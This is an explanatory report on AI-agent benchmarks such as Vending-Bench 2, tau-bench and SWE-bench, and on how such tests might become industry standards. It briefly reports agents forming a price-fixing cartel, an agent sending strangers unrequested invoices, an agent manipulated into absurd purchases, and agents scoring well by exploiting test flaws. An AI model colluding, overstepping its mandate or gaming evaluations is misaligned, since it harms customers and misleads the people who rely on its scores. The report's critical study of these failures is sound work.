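Newer models still have this problem. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the tasks in one category at least once in three attempts, but solved only 31% all three times. In another category, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either all three times or not at all.

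In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy and reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used two benchmarks, and reliability gains were moderate on one of them, τ-bench. Neither benchmark resembles running a shop for a year, which gives an agent time to recover from a mistake but also to make many more.

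Their measure of consistency for a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that fails 90% of the time. An agent that goes bankrupt in every run would score a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only when reported with the success rate.

### A fair human baseline

A balance of $15,515 is hard to interpret without some idea of what a person would have made. The only human comparison for Vending-Bench 2 is Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make $63,000. But the company's co-founder Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better than the agent running the real vending machine in Anthropic's office. The first claim puts people far ahead of agents and the second puts them about level, but neither is a measurement of human performance.

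Other benchmarks often lack a human baseline too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a test of research agents whose designers worked through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, names this as its main shortcoming. The test compares agents with published results instead, which works in science but not for an invented vending machine.

For a fair human baseline, people need the same money, time, tools, instructions and information as the agents, plus a practice run to get used to the interface. Their pay should depend on the result, since unmotivated people are too easy to beat. Several people have to take part, because luck affects one person's final balance as much as it affects one agent's.

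A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 would take a person 50 to 100 hours at one minute per message, so one run would cost $2,500 to $5,000 at $50 an hour. Designers could save money by having both people and agents run the vending machine for only a simulated month, though a good supplier or a bad habit would have less time to affect the results.

Comparing agents with people in real-money trials requires deciding what counts as equal time. An agent can work all 77 hours of Make Me a Million-Bench, while a person working eight hours a day works about 26 of them. A principal choosing between an agent and a person would want both to have the same calendar time, with wages and inference counted as operating costs. Someone interested in the quality of the decisions might instead give people as many working hours as the agent.

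A human baseline can also test the benchmark itself. The designers could recruit ten experienced shopkeepers and ten students who have never run a business. If the shopkeepers make clearly more money, the test probably involves some commercial skill. If the two groups earn about the same, the score may depend mostly on patience with the interface or on quirks of the simulated customers, and a high-scoring agent may be no better at trade than the students.

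### Scoring well without the skill

Yao and colleagues score an agent by comparing the company's database at the end of a conversation with the correct one. In the airline tasks, some customers ask for things the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Because an empty response also leaves it unchanged, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a GPT-4o agent.

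According to Rabanser and colleagues, a separate check of the airline test also found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. When they used only the other 26 tasks, the models' accuracy rose significantly. Agents also seemed better at judging their own success, because the faulty key had caused some confident, correct answers to be marked wrong.

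The developers of any benchmark can easily run this kind of check by entering an agent that acts at random as well as one that does nothing. Tests with dollar values can also give misleading scores. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

Under their checklist, designers should also clear all data from earlier runs, keep the correct answers out of the agent's environment and freeze that environment when they release the test. KernelBench, a programming benchmark, left correct answers in the computer's memory, where an agent could read them. Freezing is awkward for Vending-Bench 2, because its agents search the internet for suppliers. If those searches are live, a model tested in September may find different wholesalers from one tested in February, although both appear in the same table.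 A stored copy of the relevant websites would solve this. A test with real customers can never be frozen, which is another reason to run all the agents at the same time.

Checks inside the simulator, such as the programs that deliberately misuse a market's rules, don't stop a developer from inflating its score in a simpler way, by entering many times and publishing the best result. If a developer ran the same five-run evaluation ten times, the highest of the ten mean scores would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. OpenAI's standard error on Make Me a Million-Bench is $42.68, so this would add about $66 to its score, more than half of its lead over Anthropic.

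*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a language-model benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it, including by allowing unlimited entries. Its scoring scheme, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1, initially assumes it will happen, and awards the benchmark points for precautions. Unlimited entries have a severity of 0.8. Restricting on-demand evaluation makes this failure 70% less likely, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points.

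McGregor and colleagues used BenchRisk to score 26 benchmarks and found that each had significant risk in at least one of five areas: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. The scores depend on expert judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 possible precautions. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a checklist than as an exact grade.

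Research benchmarks and product benchmarks sometimes need opposite precautions. Researchers can improve their models faster if they can download a test and study each failure, but a test is more useful to buyers if developers haven't seen it. McGregor and colleagues therefore recommend all their precautions only for benchmarks meant to support real decisions.

### Changing the harness and the wording

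A harness can raise or lower a model's score by thousands of dollars. In the simulated software company NovaMind, both leading models did worse in popular coding harnesses than in the designers' own. Organisers can check for this effect by running several models in several harnesses. Suppose model A averages $9,000 in the organisers' harness and $6,000 in another, while model B averages $8,000 and $7,500. A wins in the first and B in the second, so the organisers can rank only the four combinations of model and harness. That ranking may be enough for a buyer, who has to choose a combination anyway, but it would not show that A is the better model.

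Small changes within one harness can also affect scores. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five rewordings of each task, renamed and reformatted the data their tools returned, and injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with the faults and new formats, but they differed much more in how they handled the rewordings. This is odd, because a person would understand "end my plan" as easily as "cancel my subscription". A business benchmark could run the same test by rewording its main instruction. If "make as much money as you can" and "maximise your bank balance" produce different winners, the ranking is too sensitive to wording to publish.

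The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other harnesses could give quite different results. Testing every combination quickly increases the number of runs. Five models in three harnesses with three sets of instructions and five runs each would take 225 simulated years. It would be reasonable to test every combination of harness and instructions on just the top few models, since people quote their rankings.

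### Whether simulated results predict real ones

People in the field have wanted to answer this question from the start. Anthropic describes its office shop as a logical next step after Vending-Bench, to see how the simulated research translates to the physical world, and Andon Labs says it installed its seven vending machines to extend its evaluations to the real world. A shop run by one agent can show that simulated success sometimes carries over, but not whether the model that ranks first in a simulation would also rank first if several models each ran a real shop.

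Few models have appeared in both simulated and real settings, and other differences complicate every comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 led Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026 with just over $8,000, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* compares this with a real vending machine that Wall Street Journal reporters drove into bankruptcy. The Claude agent running that machine had $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. But it ran on an earlier version of Claude, and the reporters were trying to trick it. The difference in results could come from the newer model, the gentler customers or both.

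GPT-5.6 Sol allows a better comparison because it took part in both kinds of test. It ranks fourth on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,619, but it earned nothing in either of the trials by Bottleneck Labs. This is a reason not to treat a simulated balance as a forecast of income. It is little evidence about rankings, since all seven models in the larger trial tied at zero. The tasks also differed, since the vending simulation supplies the customers.

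In Make Me a Million-Bench, the developers finished in the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google. Andon Labs' simulated leaderboard has the same order, with an OpenAI model first, an Anthropic model second and no Google model in the top ten. But two rankings of three competitors would match by chance one time in six, and the models differed, since the real businesses reportedly ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The match also depends on ranking by profit, because the sales Andon Labs lists would put the simulation's leader last.

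There is currently almost no evidence on whether agents that solve problems in simulation will also solve them in the real world. Vending-Bench 2 uses lessons from real vending machines to make its problems more realistic, but this doesn't show that success in its simulation will carry over.

A proper comparison would use the same models, in the same harness and the same kind of business. Andon Labs' seven machines would be a good start. Seven models could each run one machine for a month and then move to the next, until every model had managed every machine. Rotating the models and resetting the stock and cash at each change would keep a good location or a predecessor's mistakes from deciding the result. The organisers should publish the simulated ranking beforehand, so that nobody can adjust it later to fit the results.

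Even then, the two rankings would have to agree closely. A rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With seven models, it has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With five models, the orders would have to be identical. The simulation should also predict the results better than the models' release dates do, because otherwise a buyer could choose the newest model.

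### How much work a score covers

Even with an accurate forecast of how an agent would run vending machines, a principal would not know whether it can manage staff or negotiate a lease. Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks with an official catalogue of American occupations to measure how much of it they cover. GDPval had the broadest overall coverage, but it covers only 47.8% of work domains, or 11 of the catalogue's 23 job families. It covers 58.5% of the skills that many jobs share, such as getting information. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills.

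These figures overstate coverage, because a single task is enough for a whole job family to count. Some of the missing families involve mostly physical work, which a benchmark for software agents can reasonably leave out. But the imbalance is also large among desk jobs, and Wang and colleagues think designers have favoured work that is easy to specify and check. None of the 43 benchmarks has an agent run a business with capital it is given.

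Rystrøm and colleagues report that only about 30% of benchmarks include realistic simulators or conditions like those in the field. They recommend that designers define precisely what they want to measure and choose tasks that represent it. For Vending-Bench 2, a defensible definition would be "profit from one simulated vending machine over a year, in this harness". Calling the result "business ability" would require evidence that it predicts results in several other businesses.

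## How an experimental benchmark becomes an accepted standard

A benchmark can pass every validity check and still matter only to the people who built it. It can become an industry standard in three ways: developers can routinely cite it, competitors can agree on shared rules in a consortium, or an official body can adopt it in a formal standard or regulation. The main practical difference is who has to act when the test turns out to be faulty.

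### Habit: the SWE-bench tests

SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 2,294 problems that programmers had reported in twelve popular Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The benchmark then runs the tests that accompanied the human programmers' repair, and the problem counts as solved if the tests pass.

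Some of the problems were unfair, because the description was too vague or the tests demanded details it didn't mention. In August 2024, OpenAI worked with the original researchers and 93 software developers to screen the problems, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The set was free, a computer could mark the answers, and the result was a single percentage. Competing developers began to include that percentage when they announced new models, although no committee had chosen the test. Once several had done so, a developer that left it out would have seemed to be hiding a poor result.

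OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, an agent that solved all 500 problems would score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

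OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In July, it withdrew its support for that one too, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The audits helped buyers by exposing the faults. But OpenAI sells coding agents, and within two years it had popularised one test, dropped it, endorsed another and dropped that too. Its competitors could ignore each decision, so a buyer could easily end up with scores from different tests. A test can become common through habit quickly and at little cost, but then nobody has the duty to repair it or the authority to retire it.

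### Agreement: from DebitCredit to audited prices

Computer makers had a similar problem in the 1980s. In April 1985, the trade magazine Datamation published *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power*, which Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem had written with about two dozen colleagues from across the industry under the byline "Anon et al." The paper proposed three tests, of which DebitCredit became the best known.

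DebitCredit imitates a bank customer who deposits or withdraws money. The computer reads the request from a teller's terminal, updates the balances of the customer, the teller and the branch, records the transaction in a history file and sends a reply. A system's speed is the number of transactions per second it can sustain while answering 95% of them within one second. Its price is the five-year cost of the vendor's hardware and software, divided by that speed. A system that costs $2 million and handles 50 transactions per second therefore has a price of $40,000 per transaction per second.

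The test was popular, but nobody enforced the rules. Some vendors left out the terminals and the network, which made their systems look faster, and buyers couldn't compare the advertised results. In 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). In November 1989, the council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, which was based on DebitCredit but added rules for reporting results.

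A company that publishes a result must also publish a full disclosure report, detailed enough for a competitor to check or repeat the work. The price has to cover the whole system, including several years of maintenance, not just the central computer. The council at first only recommended an independent audit, but later required one from an auditor it had certified. Its advertising rules also forbid companies to quote the speed without the price.

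Gaming continued despite these rules. In 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database just to raise its TPC-A results. The council then banned "benchmark specials", features with no real use outside the test, and retired TPC-A in 1995. The more demanding TPC-C, which dates from 1992, simulates a wholesale supplier that takes orders, receives payments and checks its stock.

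The TPC's rules would have settled some arguments about economic agents. Bottleneck Labs' app business lost either $99.50 or $447 in a day, depending on whether the cost of inference is included, and a full disclosure report would have shown how the group calculated the larger figure. An advertising rule could also require anyone who quotes an agent's profit to report its operating cost and violations.

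The comparison has limits. A bank transaction either goes through or it doesn't, and rivals can agree on what a correct one looks like. They would find it much harder to agree on how many people would buy a can of soda at $2.50. A consortium for economic agents could therefore probably agree on accounting rules long before it agreed on a simulated market.

### MLPerf and the speed of machines

AI's closest equivalent to the TPC is MLCommons, a consortium that grew out of the MLPerf benchmarks of 2018 and now has more than 125 members and affiliates. MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models. According to Gimlet Labs (2026), a new member, a working group specifies the model, the data and the rules for modifying the model, and then times the hardware.

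The working groups regularly replace old tests. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, five of the eleven tests for data centres were new or updated (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons publishes the results partly for customers buying AI systems. The groups also try to keep the tests affordable. The June round of MLPerf Training added a test based on a fairly small model, and companies trained only a representative part of it to reduce the cost (MLCommons, 2026).

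MLPerf has recently added tests with "agentic" in their names. *MLPerf Client v2.0 Expands AI PC Benchmarking with Image Generation* (MLCommons, 2026) describes one for personal computers, which runs software-engineering and data-analysis agents on the machine and reports how long the model and its tools take. In July, MLCommons added another for data centres. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026), from a company that helped to build the test, says that it covers real business processes, but it measures how efficiently the infrastructure runs them. These tests can show a buyer how quickly a computer runs an agent, but not whether the agent makes good decisions.

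MLPerf can hold the model constant and compare the hardware. A test of economic agents has to hold the business constant while the model and harness vary, which is harder because the business reacts to what the agent does. So although MLPerf is good evidence that rival AI firms can agree on rules and keep them up to date, it doesn't show that they could agree on a test of business judgement.

### The Agentic Product Maturity Ladder

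MLCommons has a separate project on agents' decisions. In 2025 it helped organise a meeting of 34 organisations, including AI laboratories, software companies and safety institutes. It had asked them to imagine launching an agent with limited powers, such as placing orders or giving refunds, and to say which evaluations they would need first (MLCommons, 2025).

The resulting proposal, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), came out that December and describes a series of levels that an agent climbs separately for each task. The small-shop examples in this table are invented.

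| Level | What the agent has to show | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0, Research Grade | Research benchmarks suggest that it may be able to do the task | It does well in a simulated shop |
| R1, Capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances | It orders the right goods before they run out |
| R2, Bounded | It stays within its supported tasks | It declines to book a customer's flight |
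| R3a, Confidential | It protects private information | It doesn't tell one customer what another bought |
| R3b, Controlled | It asks for consent to consequential actions, and people can overrule it | It asks the owner before signing a lease |
| R3c, Robust | It copes with unusual circumstances | It finds new stock when a wholesaler goes bankrupt |
| R4, Secure | It resists attackers and people who want to misuse it | It refuses free goods to someone posing as the owner |
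| R5, Reliable | It is predictable, explains its actions and serves the interests it has declared | It gives the real reason for a price rise |

An agent has to reach one level before it is eligible for the next, although MLCommons can test the three parts of R3 in parallel. R5 is a catch-all for properties the lower levels leave out, and McGregor and colleagues expect to split some of them off later.

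The levels above R0 require product benchmarks. Research benchmarks are enough at R0 because McGregor and colleagues want to use them only to rule agents out. They argue that if no agent can pass a research test of airline booking, no agent is ready to book flights. But an agent that passes may have exploited some quirk of the test, so R1 includes an independent check of a passing result.

To show how this would work, MLCommons describes four fictional agents that manage stock for a convenience store. InventoryAI scores 95% on the research benchmark because its developer trained it on that benchmark, but only 54% at R1. BodegaBot, whose developer built it for the job with real shop data, scores 98% on the research benchmark and 90% at R1. A buyer who saw only the research scores would think the two agents were nearly equal.

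The argument about incapacity is weaker than it looks, because a low score is good evidence of incapacity only if somebody has checked, for example with a human baseline, that a competent agent could have scored well. OpenAI's audit found that faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were rejecting correct solutions. The airline test that McGregor and colleagues use as their example had faulty tasks too, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that safety scores also improve for almost all agents on a checked subset of tasks.

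### Building the expensive tests last

The ladder's other main purpose is to save money. A product benchmark needs independent runs, protected data and regular maintenance, and there are thousands of tasks that agents might do. McGregor and colleagues would build one for a task only when the research results suggest that some agent is close to ready, and would test agents at the higher levels only once they have reached the lower ones.

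In the convenience-store example, testing four agents on all eight parts of the ladder would take 32 evaluations. Three of the agents fail at R1, and BodegaBot scores 23% for robustness, so it isn't eligible for R4. MLCommons would need just 12 evaluations, including one still pending.

McGregor and colleagues justify the order by saying that people are unlikely to care whether an agent is bounded or secure if it can't do the job. That is usually true of the buyer, but not of everyone else. Quinn, the agent that sent strangers $12,350 in unrequested invoices, earned nothing from customers in its trial, so it would probably have failed at R1 and nobody would have tested its conduct. An official "not eligible" result might discourage a sensible company from using such an agent, but people run agents that aren't ready. A quick check for the most harmful acts should therefore accompany R1, even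 if the full conduct tests come later.

The ladder is also an awkward fit for agents that break the law for their principal's benefit. An agent that fixes the price of bottled water is still selling water, so it could pass a test of whether it keeps to its supported tasks. R4 covers attackers and people who misuse the agent, but price fixing can happen without either. It would fit best under R5, which few agents are likely to reach soon.

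### The verdict on vending machines

McGregor and colleagues applied R0 to four tasks. They looked at whether agents could succeed four times in a row at airline booking, retail orders and mobile-phone support, and concluded that none was good enough to justify an R1 benchmark. They used Vending-Bench 2 for the fourth task, managing a vending machine, and concluded that performance "may have arisen" to the necessary level, but they wanted to look at the task more closely before deciding.

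They expressed the vending scores as percentages of a $10,000 profit. They call this figure arbitrary and say much larger profits are possible, so it was only meant to indicate when the task deserves more attention. No model had reached it at the time, since the record was still about $8,000 two months later. GPT-6 Astra's average balance of $15,515, minus the $500 stake, is a profit of about $15,000, or 150% of the mark. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are also slightly above the mark, but by less than their margins of error.

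Passing the mark is weak evidence that agents are ready to run vending machines, because the mark is only about 16% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make. The ladder paper also mixes up the benchmark's two versions. It describes a score based on net worth, which belongs to the first version, but the results come from the second, which counts only the bank balance.

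It is also unclear what an R1 test for this task would look like. McGregor and colleagues want R1 tests to be unambiguous, and they define a user task as a specific change in the state of the world, such as a booked flight. A year of running a business has no single correct end. One solution is to test only the parts with clear answers, such as ordering stock in the convenience-store example, but this would leave out most of the commercial judgement. Another is to define success as, say, making at least $5,000 without a serious violation, and require the agent to do so in 95% of runs, but there would need to be a good reason for choosing $5,000.

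MLCommons doesn't appear to have taken the next step. It says it plans to list the tasks on which agents have made enough progress to justify an R1 benchmark, but there is no sign of an R1 benchmark for vending machines or of a later version of the ladder. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) still describes the ladder as a prototype.

### A claim about one agent in one company

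MLCommons has meanwhile started on a different kind of assessment, for banks and other financial firms. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues published a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, in September 2026. Hsu was formerly acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

A product benchmark rates an agent as its developer sells it. Hsu and colleagues instead want to rate it as a particular company has set it up, because the same product is much riskier with access to live accounts than in a test environment. The company states how independently the agent works, where it operates, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. Each of these claims then has one of three levels of evidence:

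| Level | Who provides the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The company, from its own documents |
| 2, Validated | The company, by testing the agent in its own systems |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor, who runs the same tests |

The overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified three of the claims but the company has only asserted that its controls work, the whole profile is at Level 1. This stops a company from using strong evidence about one claim to hide weak evidence about another. The profile also expires. In both of the draft's examples, it lasts one month or until the model, its tools or its controls change materially.

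These levels don't make agents in different companies comparable, because each company tests in its own environment. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate benchmark in which an independent assessor runs every agent through the same environment, with hidden scenarios that change regularly. They expect this benchmark to be the hardest and most expensive part of the project and have made it the last of five phases. The first phase aims only to get two institutions to describe the same agent in the same words.

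The work is at an early stage. The draft doesn't settle who would qualify as an assessor or how to prevent conflicts of interest. Hsu and colleagues say that the profile will have to be used repeatedly, predict something useful and be revised in response to failures before it can become a standard. They ask for comments on all of it, including whether agents will develop so quickly that the approach becomes obsolete.

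### Formal adoption

Formal standards bodies have more authority than a consortium, but so far they have mostly worked on other aspects of agents. The main US body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Hsu and colleagues, the priorities of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative are security evaluations, agents' identities and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). Another part of NIST is working on how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. This could help a wholesaler check that a shop's agent is allowed to sign a contract, but it wouldn't show whether the contract was a good one.

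ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee for AI standards. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and accredited auditors can certify organisations that comply. Hsu and colleagues point out that this certification does not cover how any particular agent behaves. Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, lists qualities an AI system should have, such as robustness and transparency, but Naik and colleagues note that it provides neither levels nor a procedure for assessing them.

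In Europe, the joint committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has officially recognised such a standard, companies that comply with it can presume they meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. But the Act mostly regulates categories of use and the processes around them. Hsu and colleagues object that it requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, and that it leaves the reliability of individual agents unmeasured.

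Financial regulators haven't filled the gap either. In April 2026, US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and several companies published a design for checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action, but it doesn't measure how well an agent works within those limits.

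None of these projects sets a test of how well an agent runs a business. This is unsurprising, because formal bodies need many parties to agree, and agreement is usually easier to reach when an industry has already tried something out. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, has a procedure for turning another organisation's specification into an international standard, and a benchmark that succeeded in a consortium could later go through it.

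A formal standard could also regulate how tests are run without specifying which test to use. It might require at least 25 runs, an independent assessor and a full list of costs, whatever the simulated business sells. Computer security has a precedent in the Common Criteria, under which licensed laboratories evaluate products. According to Naik and colleagues, its seven assurance levels describe how rigorously a product was evaluated, separately from the security functions it claims to have.

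### Eight conditions for a standard

These cases suggest eight conditions that a benchmark for economic agents should meet before anyone treats it as a standard.

| Condition | What it requires | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Defined task and user | The test covers a named job and helps a named kind of person decide something | "Business ability" is too vague for a shop owner or an insurer to rely on |
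| Validity evidence | High scorers also do better in comparable real businesses | An audit can confirm a score that measures the wrong thing |
| Independent governance | No single competitor can change, endorse or drop the test alone | OpenAI did all of this with the SWE-bench tests |
| Audited runs | An outsider carries out or checks every official run | Developers could otherwise publish only their best attempt |
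| Protected and refreshed data | The official scenarios are secret, and new ones replace them regularly | Models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training |
| Full cost disclosure | Every result includes inference, tools, human help and other operating costs | A profit may depend on costs that somebody else paid |
| Affordable repetition | Small developers can pay for enough runs to get a clear result | Otherwise only the largest firms can take part |
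| A rule for retirement | The organisers say in advance when they will replace the test | The $10,000 vending mark had no stated consequence |

Validity is the most important condition, because the others can't make up for its absence. A consortium could audit every run of a vending simulation, protect its data and disclose every cent, but buyers would still be misled if the agents that scored highest in the simulation did no better than the others at running real vending machines.

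A benchmark organisation can be independent even if its members have a stake in the results. The TPC's members sold the computers it tested, and AMD, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm all worked on MLPerf Client. Competitors are often good at finding fault with each other's results. The greater risk is an interest that all the members share. Every developer of agents would benefit from a test that made agents in general look safer than they are, so buyers, insurers and consumer groups should also have votes. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* working group, which runs the ladder project, accepts volunteers without experience, but unpaid members may struggle to put in as many hours as a large company's staff.

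A benchmark owned by one company is harder to establish as an industry standard. Visa recently launched a benchmark "for industry" in which 22 AI models help simulated customers decide what to buy. The models failed 42.8% of their attempts, so Visa didn't design it to make the models look good. But Visa also sells services for payments by AI agents, and other payment companies have little reason to accept a test that only Visa can change. The benchmark could still come into common use if enough developers cite it.

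Audits need consistent assessors as well as independent ones. Naik and colleagues had language models rate how well developers had built their agents, on a scale of eight levels. When the models were given the same evidence again, 27 of 30 agents received the same result. When the researchers changed the evidence, only 11 of 22 agents received the same result. An audit of an economic agent should therefore specify what evidence assessors see, and that evidence should include the complete record of the agent's messages and payments. If one assessor reads every e-mail and another reads only the accounts, they may disagree about whether the agent joined a cartel.

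### Where the conditions conflict

Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. SWE-bench's faults were found partly because anyone could read its tasks. If the tasks had been secret, OpenAI could still have noticed that its agents often failed some of them, but it would have had trouble finding out why.

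A compromise is to publish everything except the scenarios in current use. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a similar approach for AILuminate, a chatbot safety test with 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. The organisers of a vending benchmark could publish the simulator, the scoring rules and twenty practice markets, and keep another twenty secret. After six months, they could publish the secret markets and create new ones.

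The two sets would also help to detect agents that had learnt the test. If an agent averages $12,000 in the practice markets and $7,000 in the secret ones, while most others earn about the same in both, its developer has probably trained it on the practice markets, and the $7,000 is the better guide to its ability. The organisers would first have to check that the two sets are equally difficult, for example by running several simple rule-based programs in both.

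Repeating audited runs is expensive. At the token price assumed earlier, a run of Vending-Bench 2 costs $600 to $1,000 in output tokens. If an official result needed 25 runs, each entry would cost $15,000 to $25,000 before the assessor's fee. Ten developers entering a new model every quarter would spend a total of $600,000 to $1 million a year. OpenAI could easily afford its share, but a start-up that sells an agent for bookshops might not be able to.

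The organisers could follow MLPerf's example and create a shorter, cheaper test. They would need to show that a simulated month ranks agents in much the same order as a full year. If it doesn't, they could still use the short test to exclude weak agents, as in MLCommons' ladder, and save the full year for the rest. It would also be safer for the consortium to collect the fees and assign the assessors, because an assessor paid directly by developers has a reason to please them.

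Replacing a benchmark interrupts the record of scores, which people like to see rise over several years. But keeping a bad test is worse, and the organisers can run a few agents on both versions to show how the scores compare. They might agree to replace the test if an audit finds faults in more than 5% of its scenarios, if the best five agents are too close to rank, or if its scores stop predicting results in real businesses. Setting these thresholds before any developer has a leading score to defend is more important than the exact numbers.

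### The dispute over standardising early

The main argument against writing a standard now is that it may lock in the wrong target. Agents are changing quickly, and nobody yet knows which of their abilities will matter most to businesses. Developers would train agents to do well on the official test, much as some computer vendors tuned their systems for TPC-A. If that test simulated a vending machine business, the industry could spend years improving how agents deal with suppliers while neglecting how they treat employees. Large companies might also shape the rules to suit their own products and then be slow to change them.

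A poor standard can also do more harm than a poor research benchmark. Most shopkeepers have never heard of Vending-Bench 2, and those who have can see that it is an experiment. But shopkeepers might reasonably trust an official certificate without reading the details. If the certificate were wrong, a bank or an insurer that relied on it could repeat the mistake across thousands of customers.

Hsu and colleagues at MLCommons reply that companies are already using agents and need some way to judge them. They cite the bank BNY, which says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. Without a common test, buyers have to rely on each vendor's claims about its own product or pay for their own trials. Hsu and colleagues also worry that a serious accident could force regulators to act before a shared framework exists, and that the resulting rules would be crude. Both arguments come from an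 organisation whose purpose is to create benchmarks, but they are plausible.

If the industry waits to choose a standard, developers will quote some test in the meantime, and whichever is easiest to run may become the standard by habit. That happened with SWE-bench Verified, and it was a year and a half before its faults led OpenAI to stop using it. A consortium might not have chosen a better test, but it would have had a duty to check the test and a procedure for replacing it.

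The disagreement is smaller if the industry standardises reporting before it standardises the task. Firms could agree now to publish the number of runs, the starting money, every operating cost, the hours of human help and a list of violations. Almost all of this applies whatever the agent sells, and it would let buyers spot a profit that relied on free tokens or a single lucky run. The tests could stay experimental, with version numbers and expiry dates, until one has predicted results in real businesses.

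The history of the TPC supports this order. TPC-A lasted less than six years because a simple bank transaction stopped being a good test of what computers could do. The TPC kept its rules on disclosure and pricing for later benchmarks.
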